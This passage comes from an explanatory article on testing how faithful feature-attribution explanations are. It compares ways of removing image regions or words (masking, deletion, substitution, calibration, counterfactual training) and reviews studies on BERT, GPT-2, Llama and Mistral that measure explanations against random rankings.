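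MCal would also be harder to fit on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, compared with 20 for four classes. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W when there are many classes. A standard calibration method that uses a diagonal W barely reduced the skew on most of their datasets, although it might do better if fitted separately at each removal rate. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

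### When the correction hides lost evidence

MCal is trained to reproduce the model's prediction on the unmasked input, even when the mask covers all the evidence for it. In an invented example, a perfect model classifies 100 scans, 80 with tumours and 20 without. If masks hide the tumours in 40 scans, the model correctly finds no visible tumour in 60 of the masked scans. But 40 of those 60 had a visible tumour before masking, so MCal learns to answer "tumour" whenever the model finds none.

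The corrected model predicts "tumour" for all 100 masked scans. Its divergence is 0.22, compared with 0.38 for the original, so it scores better on this measure even though the original had made no mistakes. After the correction, a top-K ablation test would also give a bad score to an explanation that correctly ranked the tumour first, because removing the tumour would no longer change the prediction.

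How likely this is depends on the class frequencies. If only 50 of the 100 scans had tumours and masks hid half of those tumours, 25 of the 75 apparently empty scans would contain a tumour, and "healthy" would remain the best guess. Real models are less clear-cut, but the example shows why a low divergence doesn't prove that the correction removed only bias.

### What the correction does to LIME

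Because MCal changes the outputs, an explanation of the corrected model does not exactly explain the original. When LIME explains logits and uses the same correction throughout, its weights for a corrected class are a weighted sum of its original weights for all the classes, with coefficients from one row of W. This is because LIME's regression is linear in the scores. The constants in b do not affect the ranking of regions.

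If the original weights are mostly noise, as they may be for ResNet-50, mixing them can't recover much. The mixture could still be more useful than the original explanation, for example by subtracting the support a region gives to rival classes.

In Sridhar and colleagues' examples, LIME gave less weight to the edges of brain scans after correction. For a medical question put to GPT-4o-mini, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical side effect of the correct drug. These changes make the explanations more plausible, but the researchers say the second example needs further tests of faithfulness.

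### One score with two meanings

Sridhar and colleagues also measure comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's score after removing the top K features, but they call it sensitivity. A higher value is better when comparing explanations of one model, because it suggests that the explanation found features the model needs. But when they compare models, they treat a lower value as better, because it suggests that the model is robust to missing features, so they count the lower sensitivity of their corrected model as an improvement.

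Both interpretations are reasonable, but we can't tell from the raw number which applies. Sensitivity might fall after correction because black patches now do less harm, because the new explanation picks less important features, or because the correction shrinks all the logits, which needn't change any predictions. A model whose output didn't depend on its input would have a sensitivity of zero.

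Sufficiency has the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and the related method SHAP have lower (better) sufficiency on the corrected model, but shrinking the logits could also lower sufficiency, so raw scores from the two models aren't comparable. Comparing each model's explanations with random rankings on the same model, and counting how often predictions flip, would be more informative.

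Sridhar and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and nobody else seems to have published one as of December 2026. We therefore don't know whether LIME and random rankings would still tie on ResNet-50 with MCal.

The experiment needs a carefully chosen control. MCal learns to keep predictions unchanged under random masks, and the retained fraction of a random ranking measures almost exactly that. MCal should therefore raise the random curve by design, but it may do less for the compact masks that many explanations produce. A wider gap afterwards could come partly from this difference between random and compact masks. Masks taken from explanations of other photographs, as Brocki and Chung used, would be a fairer control.

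## Removing words: the test on language models

A text with a word deleted is still a text, but it can be as unfamiliar to a model as a photograph with black squares. Deleting a word can also reverse what a sentence means. Sridhar and colleagues showed that using placeholder words instead can skew a language model's answers.

### Four ways to remove one word

Suppose a model labels the review "The plot was not very good" as negative, and an explanation ranks "not" highest. An evaluator could remove the word in at least four ways:

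| Method | What the model receives | Grammar | Positions of later words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The plot was very good | Correct | Each moves up by one | Reversed |
| Mask or unknown token | The plot was ▢ very good | Interrupted by a symbol | Unchanged | Left open |
| Attention masking | The same tokens, but the model can't use "not" | A gap | Unchanged | Close to deletion |
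| Substitution | The plot was really very good | Correct | Unchanged if the new word has as many tokens | Depends on the new word |

Deleting "not" from "The plot was not very good" leaves a grammatical sentence, and a flip in the prediction to "positive" would correctly show that "not" mattered. Deleting "plot" instead would leave "The was not very good", and the prediction could then change because of the broken grammar.

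A mask token suits models such as BERT, which learned to fill in masked words during pretraining. Models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, had no such training. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top fifth of the words ranked by an explanation and compared the result with keeping random sets of words. On GPT-2, explanations taken from the model's attention weights beat 60 percent of the random sets when the other words were deleted, but only 13 percent when unknown or padding tokens replaced them.

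A long word may consist of several tokens, so replacing it with a single mask token would still shift the positions of the later words. *COFT* (2026), which hides sensitive words to make a model's answers fairer, therefore inserts one mask token for each token in the word.

Attention masking keeps the positions too, but this isn't always an advantage. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) compares it with real omission on 325 sets of texts, measuring how much information a source text gives about another text. The estimates were about 0.8 bits per token with omission and 6.5 to 6.7 with masking. The paper attributes the gap to shifted positions, which it says raised all the likelihoods by about the same amount. But each estimate is a difference between two log-likelihoods, so an equal increase in both would cancel out. Masking must therefore have affected some inputs much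 more than others.

The mask also has to apply from the first layer, because in later layers the tokens for neighbouring words already contain information about the hidden word. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares masking after a text encoder with actual deletion, and finds that the two agree only weakly on how much each word changed the class probabilities.

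Substituting another word produces the most natural text but adds new evidence. If a language model generates the replacement, it may put a removed "not" back, just as an image generator may fill a gap in the snow with more snow.

### Training on texts with missing words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) is an early account of why unfamiliar inputs matter for explanations of text. Hase et al. reject part of the usual argument. They say that if replacing words lowers a model's confidence, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop, and that asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

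Hase and colleagues' own objection is that these explanations are "socially misaligned". People expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data, but they also depend on other things. Take a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training, so the output depends on things like the random starting weights. Suppose models from two training runs both give "awful" a 0.9 probability of being negative, but give the mask token 0.5 and 0.8. The importance of "awful" is then 0.4 in one model and 0.1 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

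The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every text to the training data. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens and has the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Unlike the retrained networks in ROAR, the resulting model is meant to be the one people use, so the explanations and the test both apply to that model. But developers have to choose this method before training, so it can't help explain a model that already exists.

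Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from each text in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Mask tokens and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On sentences from film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa, and replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT. Averaging over a language model's guesses for the missing words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the guesses suggested the wrong class. After Counterfactual Training, the four methods they retested (all but the guessed words) gave nearly the same accuracy, which rose by up to 22.9 points.

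The training also changed explanations' scores. On yes/no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness a random search found fell from 56 to 32 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to get, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model to an extreme. The model may also have learned to use whatever words remain, so that each word actually matters less. The shortened copies keep their labels even when the words that justify those labels are gone, which rewards guessing, much as MCal's training does.

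LIME scored worse than this random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The search tries hundreds of random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score, so it optimises the test directly. LIME may therefore fall well short of the best possible score and still do much better than a random ranking.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Most tests of existing models would fail the second condition.

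### Rewriting the important words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, try to keep the altered text natural without changing the model being explained. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label.

1. Mask the 10 percent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
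2. Have the editor fill them in to suit the class that the tested model ranked second.
3. Check whether the tested model's prediction flips.
4. If it doesn't, mask another 10 percent and try again, up to 50 percent.

An explanation counts as better if the prediction flips after fewer changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They fine-tuned one for each classification task and used the other, which Google had trained to follow instructions, without further training.

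They called a text out-of-distribution if the tested model found it less likely than 99 percent of the original texts. This table gives the percentage of altered film-review sentences that crossed the line when the size of the gradient decided which words to replace:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (three versions) | 0.4–1.1 | 1.4–8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
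| Unknown token | 0.6 | 97.5 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Attention masking | 0.1 | 80.9 |

Attention masking, one of the two best methods for BERT, therefore produced very strange inputs for the instruction-tuned model. Deletion looks better, but its figure reached up to 84 percent when the words to delete were chosen with other attribution methods.

The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. About 1 percent of unaltered sentences cross the threshold by definition, so a figure of 0.0 means that sentences full of mask tokens seemed more normal than real ones. Fine-tuning may have made the model less sensitive to odd text without making its predictions on such text more reliable. However, all the replacement methods ranked the explanations similarly on the fine-tuned model, which is some evidence that its predictions were reliable. On the instruction-tuned model,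 only the editors agreed well with one another.

The editor test has its own weakness. Rewriting the adjectives is the easiest way for an editor to turn a positive review negative, so an explanation that always picked adjectives might do well even if the model relied on something else. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor could flip predictions by exploiting the tested model's shortcuts.

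Some explanations did no better than choosing words at random. With one editor, the fine-tuned model's predictions on film-review sentences flipped in 67.5 percent of cases when the words were chosen by gradient size, and in 22.5 percent when they were chosen at random. The figure was 22.0 percent for Kernel SHAP and 18.5 percent for integrated gradients. The gradient-size result shows that the test can detect a good ranking, so the problem probably lies in the other two explanations. Integrated gradients used only five steps along its path, which may have been too few.

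On news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking for the instruction-tuned model. The cause is unclear, because the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. Only about a fifth of the predictions flipped, whichever ranking was used, and with 200 articles the difference between two flip rates has a standard error of about four percentage points.

### Controlling how much text remains

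Xin Huang and Antoni Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* concerns decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, which write each token using only the tokens before it. It starts from an existing test that removes words by chance instead of selecting the top K. Each token has a score s between 0 and 1. To test whether the important words are sufficient, the evaluator keeps each token with probability s and replaces the embeddings of the others (the numbers that represent them) with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, they remove each token with probability s.

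The change in the model's output is the Hellinger distance between its next-token probabilities before (p) and after (p′):

H = √( ½ · Σ (√p − √p′)² )

This is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. If "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, H is 0.32. With H₀ as the distance when every token is zero, the two scores are

removal score = H after removing words / H₀

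keeping score = 1 − H after keeping words / H₀, or 0 if this is negative

Higher is better on both tests. Huang and Chan noticed that a method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of them, which improves its result on the keeping test whichever words they are. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the attribution methods other than Huang and Chan's own kept between 8 and 21. The random scores beat those methods on the keeping test, with 0.132 against 0.032 to 0.089, largely because they kept more text.

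Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.43, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.28 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and take the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores came last on the keeping test for the same film reviews.

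They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and later the larger Llama-3.1-70B, on two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions and two writing tasks. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Model | Keeping: random | Keeping: attribution methods | Removal: random | Removal: attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.459–0.505 | 0.779 | 0.761–0.919 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.365 | 0.419–0.467 | 0.499 | 0.490–0.520 |
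| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.510 | 0.590–0.619 | 0.377 | 0.366–0.420 |

Every method beat random on the keeping test, but on the removal test, which is closer to top-K ablation, random scored about as well as many of them. Where attributions did better, it was mostly only for π above 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs more context than a small π leaves, or whether the explanations put the top words in the wrong order.

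Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, has the best removal average on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lead depends on the yes/no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind plain attention at 0.57. Removal scores on the yes/no questions ran from 1.6 to 2.4. A score above 1 means zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them, so the model was probably reacting to the gaps as well as to the lost evidence.

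### Flip probability on the same models

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion on the three classification datasets, removing or restoring 5 percent of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original, so their deletion curve is a top-K ablation test. A larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one for insertion. These are the averages:

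| Ranking | Llama deletion | Llama insertion | Mistral deletion | Mistral insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.233 | 0.218 |

ReAGent, which replaces words with another model's suggestions and measures how the output changes, did no better than a random ranking, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time. Attention did clearly better than random, so the test can detect a useful ranking.

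The two kinds of test can rank the same methods in opposite orders. For Mistral on short film-review sentences, attention did worse than random on the controlled removal test (0.336 against 0.466) but better on deletion with flips (0.355 against 0.290). Attention ranked the words in the same order in both tests, so its poor result in the first doesn't show that it ranked them badly. The controlled removal test also depends on the sizes of the scores given to the words, and it may be poorly suited to a few very high scores among many low ones.

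### Why explanations tie with random words

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the probability of the correct next token, averaged over different values of K. A lower probability indicates a better explanation. On questions about a passage, the probability was 50.6 percent for random tokens, 50.0 for plain gradients, 17.9 for integrated gradients and 17.1 for average attention. The model, the questions and the zeros were the same for every method, so plain gradients almost certainly did about as badly as random because they are a bad explanation, not because the test is bad.

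Gradients also did worse than LRP in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which counts how many top-ranked tokens one has to mask before a language model stops making a particular mistake. Two versions of LRP corrected all 60 mistakes, while gradients failed on some.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models of up to eight billion parameters by keeping only the top-ranked fifth of the tokens and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from other texts. They compared each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. With deletion, explanations beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Nine of those 18 were close to ties, within five points of half.

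In some of the clear failures, the explanation was plainly wrong. For example, gradients on Llama-3.1-8B selected the word "a" for "gorgeous, witty, seductive". In all four such examples that Basu and Chakraborty checked, the explanation did worse than every random set under both kinds of removal.

In other cases the result depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. When Llama-3.2-3B judged whether one sentence follows from another, its attention beat 86 percent of random sets with deletion but only 43 percent with replacement. On long film reviews, it beat 71 percent with deletion and 92 percent with replacement. Neither figure is clearly the right one, because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a very odd text, while replacement words can introduce new evidence.

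Explanations can fail the test despite high raw scores. Basu and Chakraborty also removed steps from models' written reasoning. On one set of common-sense questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a high comprehensiveness of 0.95, but removing almost any steps did similar damage, and the selected steps beat only 19 percent of random selections.

Larger units may be easier to remove cleanly. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept text, images, sound and video. They replaced whole passages, pictures or seconds of a recording with blank tokens, black frames or silence of the same length, so everything else kept its position. Replacing the parts that their attention-based method ranked highest always lowered the probability of the model's own answer more than replacing the same number of random parts. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, replacing the top two of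 15 document excerpts made each token of the answer about 27 percent less likely, on average, than replacing two random ones. The gap was much smaller for video, where neighbouring seconds show nearly the same thing.
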